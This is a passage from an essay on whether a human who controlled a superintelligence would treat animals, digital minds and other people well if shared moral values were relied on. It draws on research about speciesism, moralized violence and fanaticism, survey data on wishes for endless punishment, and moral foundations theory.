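*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, tested the effects of species and intelligence separately. The researchers told 122 Americans and 185 Spaniards, both children and adults, that magical snow had made some humans and monkeys very clever and others much less so, but that all of the humans and monkeys could feel pain and emotion equally. In both countries, children were less inclined than adults to put the human first, even when the human and the monkey were equally clever. American adults also preferred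 the cleverer of two people and the cleverer of two monkeys, while American children showed no clear preference. Adults therefore seem to value both intelligence and being human.

### Farmed animals

Farmed animals are the closest existing test of how people treat beings wholly in their power. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and estimate that by 2025 factory farms were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals. This appears to be a yearly figure, since they also write that humans kill about 200 million chickens a day. If so, it amounts to about nine land animals a year for every person.

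Very different moral traditions have failed to prevent large chicken and pig farms, which operate in the United States, Brazil, China and Thailand, among many other countries. Meat consumption has also been rising in Brazil, Russia, India and China, according to *Animal Sentience And Suffering*, a summary by Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates.

People generally think that animals have feelings. Neldner, Maurits and colleagues (2026) interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents and 190 adults in 33 communities for *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind*. Participants generally said that animals have thoughts and feelings. In every society they denied that animals think as humans do, but an animal can suffer without human thoughts.

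Most people don't want to hurt animals, yet most eat them, a conflict psychologists call the meat paradox. People can ease this conflict by believing that the animals have lesser minds. In research that Caviola and colleagues review, people judged pigs, cows and chickens less able to suffer than cats, dogs and horses, and they played down animals' minds more when they expected to eat meat soon. *Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (2024) reports that vegetarians and vegans attribute more mental ability and moral standing to animals than meat eaters do, even to widely disliked animals.

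Sympathy for animals can also lead people to justify harming them. Faunalytics' *Views On Animals Shaped By Cultural And Personal Factors* summarises a survey of 20,996 people in 23 countries. Those who believed more strongly that animals feel pain and emotion were less speciesist, but they were also more convinced that eating meat is normal, natural and nice. They may have had more need of these justifications because eating meat made them more uncomfortable. This is only a correlation, but if the explanation is right, a controller could feel real pity for animals and still find reasons not to act on it.

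A more hopeful finding is that people who know more about farming practices tend to eat less meat, at least in the mostly Western research that Northrope (2024) cites. But people who have already given up meat may also be more willing to learn how farms work.

### Traditions that protect animals

Some traditions require much more concern for animals. Jains regard non-violence towards all living things as a central duty. Observant Jains eat no meat, and many avoid root vegetables because digging them up kills the plant and small creatures in the soil. The first precept of Buddhism is to refrain from killing living beings, though many Buddhists eat meat from animals that others have killed. Jainism shows that human care can extend to insects, and that a community can live by such a rule for many centuries. But there are only a few million Jains, so a controller is unlikely to be one.

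Other rules against eating an animal may have little to do with concern for it, or may protect only one species. *International Animal Welfare Support* (2024) explains that Hindus regard cows as sacred and that pork is less common in some countries where most people are Muslim. But Muslims who refuse pork don't do so for the pig's sake, and reverence for cows doesn't protect chickens.

A religion's teaching is also a poor guide to what people in a region believe. Neldner and colleagues describe Buddhism and Hinduism as emphasising the unity of humans and other animals, and Christianity and the other Abrahamic religions as emphasising their separateness. Yet in the 23-country survey, people in Eastern countries agreed more strongly than Westerners with putting human needs first and using animals as resources, although Indians found it harder than others to justify eating meat. The samples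 were not fully representative and included nobody from Africa or the Middle East, so the contrast may partly reflect who answered.

### What digital minds would have to overcome

How a controller treated digital minds would probably depend on whether he thought they could feel. *The relation between attributions of mental capacities and moral standing* (2026) reports a study of 1,255 people in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In all six countries, the moral standing people gave an entity was most closely related to how sentient they thought it was. This is encouraging because it suggests that people almost anywhere would have some concern for a machine if they became convinced it could suffer.

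Convincing them could be very hard. If people credit a pig with less of a mind when they are about to eat it, a controller who profits from digital workers has a similar motive to doubt that they feel anything. He would also find their pain easier to doubt than a pig's, because a pig has a nervous system much like a human's and squeals when someone hurts it. An AI system's words are weak evidence either way, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any, and its developers can train it to deny having feelings.

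Even if everyone accepted that a digital mind was sentient, people might not treat it as an equal. *Becoming Speciesist* reviews earlier experiments in which most adults chose to save a human over a chimpanzee that the researchers had described as more intelligent and equally sentient. If adults favour humans simply for being human, they would not treat a digital mind as an equal, however intelligent or sentient it was. They might treat it worse than a chimpanzee, because it could lack the face and body that help people sympathise with animals.

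People close to the technology already disagree about how much digital minds matter. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors. They also recount a *New York Times* report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Page looked forward to a competition that the best kind of intelligence would win. A controller from the AI industry might therefore care a great deal about digital minds, but one with Page's view could be dangerous to humans.

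### Victims who cannot protest

MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to doubt that moral progress will extend to animals and digital minds on its own. Much of the past progress against discrimination, subjugation and cruelty happened because victims argued, protested, went on strike and built movements. Chickens can't do any of this, and although digital minds might be able to, their makers could design them never to complain.

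Such a design could take two forms. In one, the mind suffers but can't say so, and anyone who cared about it would object if they knew. In the other, the mind willingly serves humans and enjoys it, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think might still be wrong. Care gives little reason to object to this second form, because the mind is happy. The objection would have to come from fairness, or from a belief that nobody should create a person to be a servant, and people who share the value of care could easily disagree about that.

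Reciprocity wouldn't do much to protect digital minds either. Human workers can usually demand something for their labour because they can refuse to work, but the designer of a digital worker can remove both its wish and its ability to refuse.

The history is more mixed than the argument implies, because people have often helped victims who couldn't win on their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves mention that many countries gave up slavery under pressure from Britain. Campaigners have also won laws against cruelty to animals, which can't campaign for themselves, so progress doesn't strictly require the victims to protest.

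But the people who protested on others' behalf needed some power of their own, such as votes, money, newspapers or a navy. Animals already have few organised defenders in some countries where many people sympathise with them. According to Faunalytics' *Global Attitudes Towards Animal Welfare*, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia have few advocacy organisations relative to public support for animal welfare. A controller who held all the power could ignore both the protesters and the wider public.

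### Whether the circle will keep widening

Optimists reply that the moral circle has been widening for centuries and will probably continue to. Crimston and colleagues give two examples. In 2008, Spain took steps towards granting great apes a right to life and freedom from torture, and in 2012 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that meat consumption has risen vastly and conditions for farmed animals have worsened. Both claims can be true, since attitudes may improve while cheaper meat and larger herds increase the harm.

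This reply holds only if whatever widened people's moral concern would keep influencing the controller. If people grew kinder because they reasoned better and learned more, a controller with a superintelligent adviser might become kinder still. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider other explanations, which would not make a controller kinder. Liberal values may have spread through historical luck, because they suited industrial economies, or because trading partners had reasons to conform.

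Part of the change may also come from new generations replacing old ones. In the boat experiments, older adults favoured humans over dogs more than younger adults did. Wilks and colleagues suggest this could reflect a shift between generations. If so, a controller who used advanced medicine to stay alive and in power could stop the process.

### Cruelty as a by-product

Another reply is that hardly anyone wants animals to suffer. Farmers crowd chickens together because it makes meat cheap, and most customers would be glad to have the same meat without the suffering. Technology might provide it, for example by growing meat from cells. An intelligent enough system could also design machines that do the work we need but feel nothing. The controller would then have no motive for cruelty and could be kind while giving up almost nothing.

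This is a strong reply, and the meat paradox supports it, since people who enjoyed animals' pain would have no discomfort to explain away. But it holds only if three things are true. The first is that the suffering is a by-product. In bullfighting and hunting for sport, the contest or the kill is part of what people value. Some people may also like the idea of mastery. *People with dark personality traits show less concern for animal rights* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study that linked psychopathy and sadism to stronger belief in human dominance over animals.

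The substitute also has to satisfy people's reasons for using animals. Meat-eaters commonly say that meat is natural, normal, necessary and nice. Meat grown from cells could be just as nice and would make slaughter unnecessary, but some people would still prefer the old kind because they consider it natural or because their family has always eaten it. If a controller gave animals no weight, even a tiny preference of this sort would be enough reason to keep slaughtering them.

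Finally, someone has to know which digital minds can feel. If the abilities that make a system useful also cause it to feel, there may be no unfeeling substitute. People might also want minds that feel for some purposes. Someone who wants a digital companion to love him may not be satisfied with an imitation, and a sadist would want his victims to actually suffer.

### Why numbers matter

A controller who added up harms would have some reason to spare foreigners, because there are billions of them. Large numbers don't protect farmed animals and digital workers in this way, because each one brings a further benefit to its owner. Suppose the controller decides whether to use a digital worker by the same test as for harming outsiders, where w is the weight he gives the worker's welfare relative to a human's. Using a million workers instead of one multiplies both the benefit to humans and the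 harm to the workers by a million, so his decision stays the same. If w is 0.01, he will accept up to 100 units of harm to digital minds for each unit of benefit to humans.

How good or bad the outcome is still depends greatly on how many beings it affects. If farms kill 73 billion chickens a year and each lives for about six weeks, as is typical of fast-growing breeds, more than 8 billion are alive at any time. The true number is higher because laying hens and slower-growing chickens live longer. There are therefore at least as many chickens as people, and a floor that protected only humans would already leave out most of the beings under human control.

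Digital minds could make the imbalance far greater, since software is easy to copy. In an invented example, a controller gives every human a life worth 1, and there are 100 digital minds for each human. If each digital mind has a life slightly worse than nothing, at −0.05, the total for each human is 1 − 5, or −4. By that measure, the outcome would be worse than extinction even though the controller treated every person on Earth well. If each digital life were worth +0.05 instead, the total would be 6.

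The sum assumes that digital minds can be sentient and that it makes sense to add up welfare across different beings. Many people reject one or both of these assumptions. Someone who accepts both should care more about how a controller would treat digital minds than about how he would treat people. In this example, a floor that covered every human but no one else would protect fewer than 1 percent of those living under him.

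## Violence and atrocity committed for moral reasons

A controller might mistreat digital minds because his care and fairness don't extend to them. Those same values could also lead him to kill people, if he believes that justice or his children's safety requires it. Such moralized violence, which its perpetrators regard as right or required, threatens the argument from shared values more directly than cruelty does, because a person could commit it while holding every value in the common core.

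### Violence as a duty

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai argue in *Virtuous Violence* (2014) that the perpetrators of most violence think they are doing right, though Fiske and Rai don't defend the violence. In their account, people hurt and kill mainly to make their relationships the way they think relationships ought to be. They describe four models of relationships, each of which can give people reasons for violence.

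| Relational model | What people think it requires | Violence it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| Communal sharing | Unity within the group | Killing a relative who has shamed the family |
| Authority ranking | Obedience to superiors, who owe protection in return | Beating a disobedient child or soldier |
| Equality matching | Even exchange | Taking an eye for an eye |
| Market pricing | Proportion between costs and benefits | Bombing a town to save a larger number of lives |

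Equality matching is a form of reciprocity, and market pricing resembles fairness in the sense of pay in proportion to work. Reciprocity and fairness, two of the three values in the common core, can therefore justify violence directly. This is consistent with many societies treating revenge as a duty.

Fiske and Rai's claim that most violence is morally motivated is hard to defend. They gather examples from many cultures and periods, but these can't establish what share of all violence is moralized. Perpetrators also have reasons to invent moral motives afterwards. A man who beats his wife will probably say that she deserved it, whatever made him do it. The four models are also so flexible that almost any act could fit one of them. Even a mugger who hits a victim for answering back could be said to be enforcing his authority. But the argument from shared values has a problem even if moralized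 violence is fairly rare, because one controller who killed out of duty could violate the minimum standard of conduct that shared values are supposed to guarantee.

### Seeing victims as human

Someone might hope that empathy would instead limit the harm a controller does. On this view, people commit atrocities only when they stop seeing their victims as fully human, so a controller who understood what his victims felt would stop.

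In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested whether seeing victims as less human makes people more willing to harm them. Violence is instrumental when people harm someone to get something else, such as money. In the surveys, participants who thought victims were less able to think and feel were more supportive of sweatshop labour, animal experiments and drone strikes that kill civilians as a side effect. They were no more supportive of the death penalty or of drone strikes that kill terrorists. In experiments, dehumanizing descriptions made people more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm one for behaving immorally.

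The researchers explain this by saying that a thief would rather not think about his victim's feelings, while a punisher wants a victim who can deserve blame, feel pain and understand the reason for it. The evidence is limited because participants only gave opinions or imagined hurting someone. Nazi propaganda also seems to conflict with this explanation because it called Jews subhuman, though it accused them of plotting against Germany too, which requires a mind.

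If the researchers are right, empathy, in the sense of understanding others, protects people from only some controllers. A superintelligence could show a controller exactly what his victims were going through. This might shame a controller who exploited them for profit, but one who was punishing them might conclude that the punishment was working.

### From shared values to mass killing

Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS, gave two secret speeches in the occupied Polish city of Posen in October 1943, the first to SS generals and the second, two days later, to senior Nazi party officials. In both, he spoke openly about the extermination of the Jews and justified it by appealing to values that most of the world shares.

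Himmler appealed first to loyalty. He told the generals that they had a moral right, and a duty to their own people, to kill the Jews, who he said wanted to kill them. Nearly everyone accepts that a nation may defend itself against murderers. His claim was monstrous because it rested on the false belief that Jews were the murderers, and good values don't prevent people from being wrong about who is dangerous.

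Equal concern for outsiders doesn't block this step either. Suppose a controller gives every life the same weight and believes that a group of one million people will, with probability p, kill 80 million others unless he kills the group first. If he simply adds up lives, he will kill them when

p × 80 million > 1 million,

so a suspicion of just over 1.25 percent is enough. He would need some further scruple, such as a rule against killing people who have done nothing, to hold back.

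A controller who believes that his victims are guilty can justify killing them as fair. This belief may be more dangerous than fear, because fear should fade when the threat does. Even if a superintelligence protected him from every enemy, he could remain just as convinced that they deserved to suffer. People can also extend guilt from what someone does to what he thinks, and then to his family. In 1937, Stalin promised to destroy anyone who threatened the unity of the state by deeds or thoughts, and drank to the destruction of "all enemies, themselves and their kin".

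Care for future generations can remove the remaining limits on violence. In the second speech, Himmler asked his audience to accept his order to murder women and children as well as men. He said he didn't feel entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge on German sons and grandsons.

This reasoning becomes more powerful as the expected future population grows. If a controller expects a trillion people to live in the future, and thinks that killing 10 million people now would raise the chance of their living well by 0.01 percentage points, he expects to gain 100 million good lives. A superintelligence could make such numbers realistic, but his 0.01 estimate might be no better founded than Himmler's beliefs about Jews.

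Himmler also praised his men for having stayed "decent" among the corpses, and said that none of them had the right to take even a watch or a cigarette from the dead. The speeches don't prove what moved him, because he wanted to make his listeners complicit, and a shared justification helps with that. But he evidently expected them to find the justification persuasive, and also to feel pity. He complained that every German knew one decent Jew they wanted to spare.

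Jonathan Leader Maynard, a political theorist, argues in *Ideology and Mass Killing* (2022) that this pattern is common. He thinks the ideas behind mass killing are usually extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security and war. Those who justify it portray the victims as a threat, declare them guilty, promise future benefits and insist that there is no alternative. They don't need to convince everyone, because many people take part out of obedience, ambition or fear. Someone who controlled a superintelligence wouldn't need those people's help, so he would only have to convince himself.

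### Fanaticism and sacred values

Most people who believe in some threat, and in somebody's guilt, never kill anyone. Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, are concerned with people who hold such beliefs without doubt and act on them without limit. They define ideological fanaticism by three traits:

1. absolute certainty about facts and morals;
2. a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them";
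3. readiness to use any means, including brutal violence.

All three are matters of degree, and the most dangerous fanatics score high on each. A Nazi with real doubts could change his mind, and someone full of hatred who rejected violence would do much less harm. Strong convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

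People often use the word "fanatic" for anyone whose convictions they dislike. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, notes that the American senator John Calhoun called the campaign against slavery fanatical, while abolitionists said the same of slavery's defenders. Enlightenment philosophers such as Locke and Kant thought a fanatic was someone who held an unshakeable ideal, refused to examine it rationally, and claimed some special authority for it, such as a revelation. Katsafanas objects that such a person may be peaceful. On his account, a fanatic also has sacred values, needs to treat them as unconditional to preserve his psychological unity, feels threatened when others don't accept them, and identifies with a group that does.

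His main example is Charles Freeman, a farmer and mail carrier in Massachusetts in the 1870s. Freeman came to believe that God wanted him to sacrifice someone, as Abraham had been willing to sacrifice Isaac. The next day he gave a generous meal to a hungry stranger. That night he killed his daughter, whom he loved, after holding up the knife for a long time to give God a chance to stop him. When she did not rise from the dead on the third day, he calmly explained that a "day" in scripture could be of any length. Doctors today might well diagnose him with psychosis, so political fanatics may not be much like him. But he seems to have really cared about other people, and that didn't save his daughter because he put obeying God first.

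A sacred value is one that a person refuses to trade for anything else, which makes fanatics hard to bargain with. Althaus and colleagues cite research in which offers of compensation for giving up a sacred value backfired, and mention the site in Jerusalem that is holy to both Jews and Muslims. Extremists on each side have murdered leaders who were willing to compromise, Yitzhak Rabin in Israel and Anwar Sadat in Egypt. Superintelligence could give a controller almost unlimited wealth, but that would not persuade him to give up a goal he considers sacred.

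Sacred values could also help the argument from shared values. A controller who treated a ban on torture as sacred would refuse to torture anyone, however much good he thought it would do, and this would firmly limit how badly he treated people. Althaus and colleagues point out that human rights are relatively safe to hold sacred because a ruler can respect them in many kinds of world, while a long list of religious or racial demands leaves far fewer acceptable worlds. But they also observe that governments which profess human rights often trade them off against other goals in practice. The argument would need nearly everyone to hold such a ban sacred, which is a much stronger requirement than caring about other people.

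Nobody knows how many people are fanatics, but Althaus and colleagues guess 500 million to 1 billion, or 6 to 12 percent of the world's population, based mostly on surveys about support for religious or political violence. Many of the surveys are 10 to 20 years old, and the estimate depends heavily on how fanaticism is defined. Few of these people have any connection to an AI laboratory, and the states that fanatics clearly govern produce about 0.5 percent of the world's economic output. But fanatics are more willing than most people to seize power by force, and most of those who have ruled states took control through a coup or a revolution.

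### Who did the killing since 1800

Althaus and colleagues looked for historical evidence that fanaticism matters by listing 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths. They judged fanaticism to be a major driver of eight of the ten, including the Holocaust, Stalin's and Mao's killings, and the Taiping Rebellion in China. The two exceptions were the First World War and Leopold II's rule in the Congo.

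They classified motives and regimes only for episodes with more than 500,000 deaths, which killed 253 million people. Fanatical actors caused 174 million of these deaths (69 percent), and actors without a fanatical ideology caused 40 million (16 percent). The smaller episodes killed only about 13 million people, so whatever drove them, the fanatical share of deaths across all 116 episodes must be between 65 and 70 percent. Totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly all of private life, caused 60 percent of the deaths in the larger episodes, and democracies caused less than 3 percent.

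These figures depend on which famines are counted and how they are classified. The list leaves out famines that the researchers considered unintended, including the one that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million deaths) and those in British India (25 to 30 million). It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s because of evidence that Stalin deliberately made it worse. Adding the Chinese and Indian famines, and classifying the Chinese one as fanatical but not the Indian ones, would lower the fanatical share only to about 65 percent.

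Other choices also make little difference. The Taiping Rebellion's total of more than 20 million deaths includes those from disease and hunger, and only about half were from direct violence. Leaving out the rest would reduce the overall share by a percentage point or two. Adjusting for the size of the world's population would probably bring the Napoleonic Wars into the top ten and leave seven fanatical episodes there instead of eight. The Atlantic and Arab slave trades each killed more than 15 million people, but mostly before 1800, so the starting date excludes most of those deaths.

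The researchers' judgment about motives matters more than any of this. They say they aren't historians and are still unsure about many of the classifications. They consider fanaticism one of the few most important causes in each of the eight worst cases it drove, but economic collapse, old grievances and rivalry for power also contributed. The 69 percent is therefore not the share of people who would have lived without fanatics.

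### Ambition and liberal violence

Sceptics can say that people would seek power and land anyway, and that ideology only supplies the excuse. The Mongols, for example, killed on an enormous scale though they were known for religious tolerance. One reader of the essay compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample just as many people without him.

Competition for power can't explain why some regimes killed so many more people than others, because, as Althaus and colleagues agree, it was present in essentially every atrocity. They also point out that Hitler, Lenin and Mao expressed their violent convictions long before they ruled. Hitler published his racial theories in 1925, almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. It is also hard to see how the Holocaust increased German power, since it used up trains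 and labour in the middle of a war.

Althaus and colleagues note that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always had strongly elevated dark traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy, while many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. This is somewhat reassuring if an ordinary person controls a superintelligence, because ordinary people have mostly joined such movements rather than started them. But an ordinary follower could also gain control, and he would still hold the movement's beliefs.

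Another objection is that confident liberal states have also killed on a large scale. Maynard includes the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War among his cases. In Indonesia, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in a purge of communists in 1965 and 1966, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments. An Indonesian scholar raised this case in response to the fanaticism essay, arguing that people who consider themselves reasonable and their values universal can also be dangerous.

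One of the authors replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove those killings, and that the United States had violated its own principles by supporting them. He added that liberal democracies have ways of correcting themselves, such as elections, courts and a free press, and that the American government eventually released the documents. The low death toll for democracies gives this reply some support, though democracies were also scarce for much of the period. But the reply risks making the theory impossible to refute, because if liberals who support a massacre count as fanatics for that reason, no massacre can count as evidence against liberals.

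The reply also gives little reason to trust a controller. A sincere liberal in sole control of a superintelligence would have no elections, courts or newspapers to check how he applied his principles.

### A survey about endless punishment

Most people think that at least some wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and not only because punishment deters crime. This view, retributivism, is a common form of fairness. People who hold it usually want to punish only a small number of serious offenders, and don't want the suffering to be extreme or endless. Althaus and colleagues fear that fanatics drop both limits, and surveyed people to see how many already have.

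In one survey, 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. The first was that if there were no hell, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". The second was that the world should have "a system" that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever, and the third was that the participant would create such a system if they could.

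In separate questions, the researchers asked participants how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, from "Not at all" to "Forever", and what percentage of all people deserve to feel it forever. They called a participant "consistent and concerning" if he or she agreed with a statement, chose "Forever" and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

| Statement | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
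|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

More than half of the participants thought that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, and a quarter thought that at least 7 percent did, or about 560 million people.

The results come from 1,084 people, about a third of those who took the survey. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks, gave an implausible age or admitted to answering dishonestly. They also excluded people whose answers clearly contradicted each other, such as someone who said that 80 percent of humanity deserved very happy lives and 60 percent deserved endless pain. Stricter rules left 748 people, who gave similar but somewhat less punitive answers.

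With an average of about 180 people per country, a result of 12 percent has a margin of error of roughly 5 points from chance alone. The margin is probably wider for Pakistan, where only 13 percent of the sample passed the checks. Even the Pakistani respondents who passed gave inconsistent answers. Of these, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions.

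Comparisons between countries are weaker still. The samples came from online panels and were not representative, and the researchers recruited British and American participants through one platform and participants in the other four countries through another. Professional translators worked on the questions, but words such as "evil" and "deserving" may still mean different things in different languages. The higher figures for China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey could therefore be partly due to the method.

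Careless answers probably explain some of the results, but not all. If the duration question had ten options, someone clicking at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and choose "Forever" one time in ten, so only about 4 percent of random answers would count as consistent and concerning. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could add more such answers, because agreeing with any of the three statements was the punitive answer.

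Sadism doesn't seem to explain much of the desire to create hell. The correlation between them was 0.25, or about 6 percent of the variance. Answers to questions about fanatical attitudes had slightly stronger correlations with that desire, between 0.26 and 0.37. One question asked whether society should always follow the participant's core principles, even if other people disagreed. Religion isn't a full explanation either, since most people in China and Britain are atheists or agnostics. Althaus and colleagues also know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build a hell, and they expect most believers to consider the idea blasphemous.

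The most serious objection is that the answers don't show what participants would actually do. Ticking a box about evil people has no consequences, and a participant in a hurry may only have meant that evil is bad. Many people have violent fantasies they would never act on. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, known for his humane view of human behaviour, has described in detail the torments he imagines for Hitler, but insists he wouldn't want to carry them out.

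Althaus and colleagues accept that the answers may not reflect real commitments, but argue that a powerful AI could make acting on a wish as easy as answering a survey, because its controller would only have to say what he wanted. People have found killing easier as weapons have let them do it from further away. The crew that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima probably couldn't have killed the city's inhabitants by hand.

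Unlike someone filling in a survey, a controller would have time to look at what he had done and stop it. Even if nine in ten of the people who wanted to create hell would recoil from the real thing, between 1 and 2.5 percent of the participants would still go through with it. That share is at least as large as the rough estimate of 1 percent for severe psychopathy. These people would be acting on their idea of fairness, so making them rich and safe would not remove their motive.

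## Loyalty, authority and purity when one person sets the order

The survey participants who wanted to create hell wanted some people to suffer. A controller could wish everyone well and still take away most of their freedom, because care and fairness are only part of what people mean by morality. Many people also think that everyone should be loyal to the group, obey proper authorities and live purely, and some want the law to require this.

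### Individualizing and binding foundations

In 2004 the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory to explain why similar moral concerns appear around the world while moral rules differ so much. In their view, people everywhere can develop the same few kinds of concern, and each culture builds its own morality on them. The original list had five of these foundations. Care and fairness, called the individualizing foundations, protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity, called the binding foundations, hold groups together.

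Purity is the least familiar of these values to many Western readers. In one Indian study, Brahmins thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because doing so broke the rules about pollution by death. Nobody is hurt or cheated if he does, so care and fairness can't explain the rule.

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues revised the theory's main questionnaire. They split fairness into equality and proportionality, which gave six foundations. They then wrote six statements for each foundation, such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue". In 19 nations, 3,902 people rated how well each statement described them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). The table shows the averages for nine of the nations.

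| Nation | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.24 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

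People scored high on care almost everywhere, and highest in countries that also put great weight on loyalty, authority and purity. These results show no sign that societies which prize obedience and chastity care less about suffering. But some of the pattern probably arises because people in some countries agree more readily with statements of any kind. Egypt had the highest average on five of the six foundations and Japan the lowest on five. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) also notes in *Decoding morality across cultures* that the samples covered only people educated enough to complete the survey online, so they left out a good part of each country.

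Religious affiliation accounted for about 46 percent of the variance in purity scores, compared with about 8 percent for care. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45.

These comparisons are fair only if the same answer reflects the same level of concern in every country. Atari and colleagues checked what share of the questionnaire's statistical parameters differed between nations, and treated up to 25 percent as acceptable. Among the parameters for the baseline level of people's answers, 5.3 percent differed for care, 24.6 percent for loyalty and 39.5 percent for purity. So countries seem to differ most on purity, but their purity scores are also the hardest to compare. The statement that the body is like a temple was a particular problem.

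Psychologists also disagree about how many foundations there are. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that the original five held up across 30 societies, but Atari and colleagues cite a 27-country test of a short questionnaire that found that its scores could not be compared across countries. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, studied 11,496 people and found that the five fitted their answers poorly. Care and fairness each remained a single foundation, while loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country. A controller devoted to his family and one devoted to his nation could therefore get the same loyalty score and rule very differently.

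The division between individualizing and binding concerns may be partly American. In data from the United States, care and equality formed one cluster and the other four foundations formed another. Atari and colleagues found that division in only two of the 19 nations, Ireland and New Zealand. In 16 nations all six foundations formed a single cluster, and in 14 nations authority had the strongest links to the other foundations. Some of this clustering could also come from people's tendency to agree with statements in general, because agreement with any statement counted as moral concern.

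If the finding is right, though, it is a problem for the argument from shared values. Defenders treat care and fairness as the core, and rules about obedience or chastity as local additions that a decent controller could set aside. Many people may not divide their morality that way, and may see teaching a child to obey as part of caring for the child.

### Authoritarianism or social glue

Binding concerns have a poor reputation among some political psychologists. *Mapping the Connections Between Politics and Morality* (2013) links them to right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for conformity over openness) and to the belief that the world is dangerous. It also reports that people who give less weight to care and fairness tend to score higher on social dominance orientation (a preference for inequality between groups) and to see life as a competitive jungle.

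Critics of moral foundations theory conclude that loyalty, authority and purity may not deserve to be called moral. People who give these concerns more weight tend to be more hostile to other groups and more likely to support discrimination, while people who give more weight to fairness and avoiding harm tend to be less so.

Haidt and his colleague Jesse Graham see loyalty, authority and purity more favourably. They argue that these concerns tie people into families, congregations and nations, which helps them cooperate and gives their lives meaning. A daughter who nurses her father through years of dementia may be acting out of duty as much as affection, and he is better off for it. Both views could be right, since whatever holds a group together can also turn it against outsiders.

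Research on social norms gives the favourable view some support. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) contrasts tight cultures, which have many strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them, with loose cultures, which have weaker norms and more tolerance. The study surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations. Participants said how strictly people in their country enforced norms, and judged whether 12 kinds of behaviour, such as kissing, arguing and singing, were appropriate in 15 settings, such as funerals and bedrooms.

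Gelfand links tightness, or the strictness of a nation's norms, to threats the nation has faced, including crowding, scarce resources, invasion and disease. Strict norms help people coordinate when their survival depends on it. But she also links tightness to autocracy and government control of the media. These are correlations, so they can't establish which came first, but they suggest that norms that help people survive threats such as famine often come with institutions that suppress complaints.

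Tight communities can suit their members well. The Hutterites, Christians who live in colonies and hold their property in common, were among the tightest of 21 traditional societies in an early study that Gelfand cites. A Hutterite who finds the life unbearable can move to the nearest town, though he may lose his home and the company of his family. The colonies can be this strict without trapping their members because the countries around them are much looser.

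### How many people want their morality made law

Silver, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World*, report surveys of nearly 55,000 people for the Pew Research Center. They counted people as religious nationalists only if they belonged to their country's historically predominant religion and considered it very important both to national identity and that the national leader share their beliefs. These people also had to want scripture to influence the law and to prevail over the will of the people when the two conflict.

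Religious nationalists were a minority in all 35 countries with full data. They made up 46 percent of adults in Indonesia, 45 percent in Bangladesh, 32 percent in Kenya, 13 percent in Brazil and 6 percent in the United States. In nine of the 18 high-income countries, they made up 1 percent or less.

Support for particular policies was much wider. In Bangladesh, 77 percent of adults said the Quran should outweigh the will of the people. About nine in ten Muslims in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Malaysia wanted sharia to be the official law for Muslims, compared with about a third in Turkey. About a third of Israeli Jews wanted halakha, or Jewish law, to be the state law for Jews. Support ranged from 4 percent among secular Jews to roughly nine in ten among the most observant groups.

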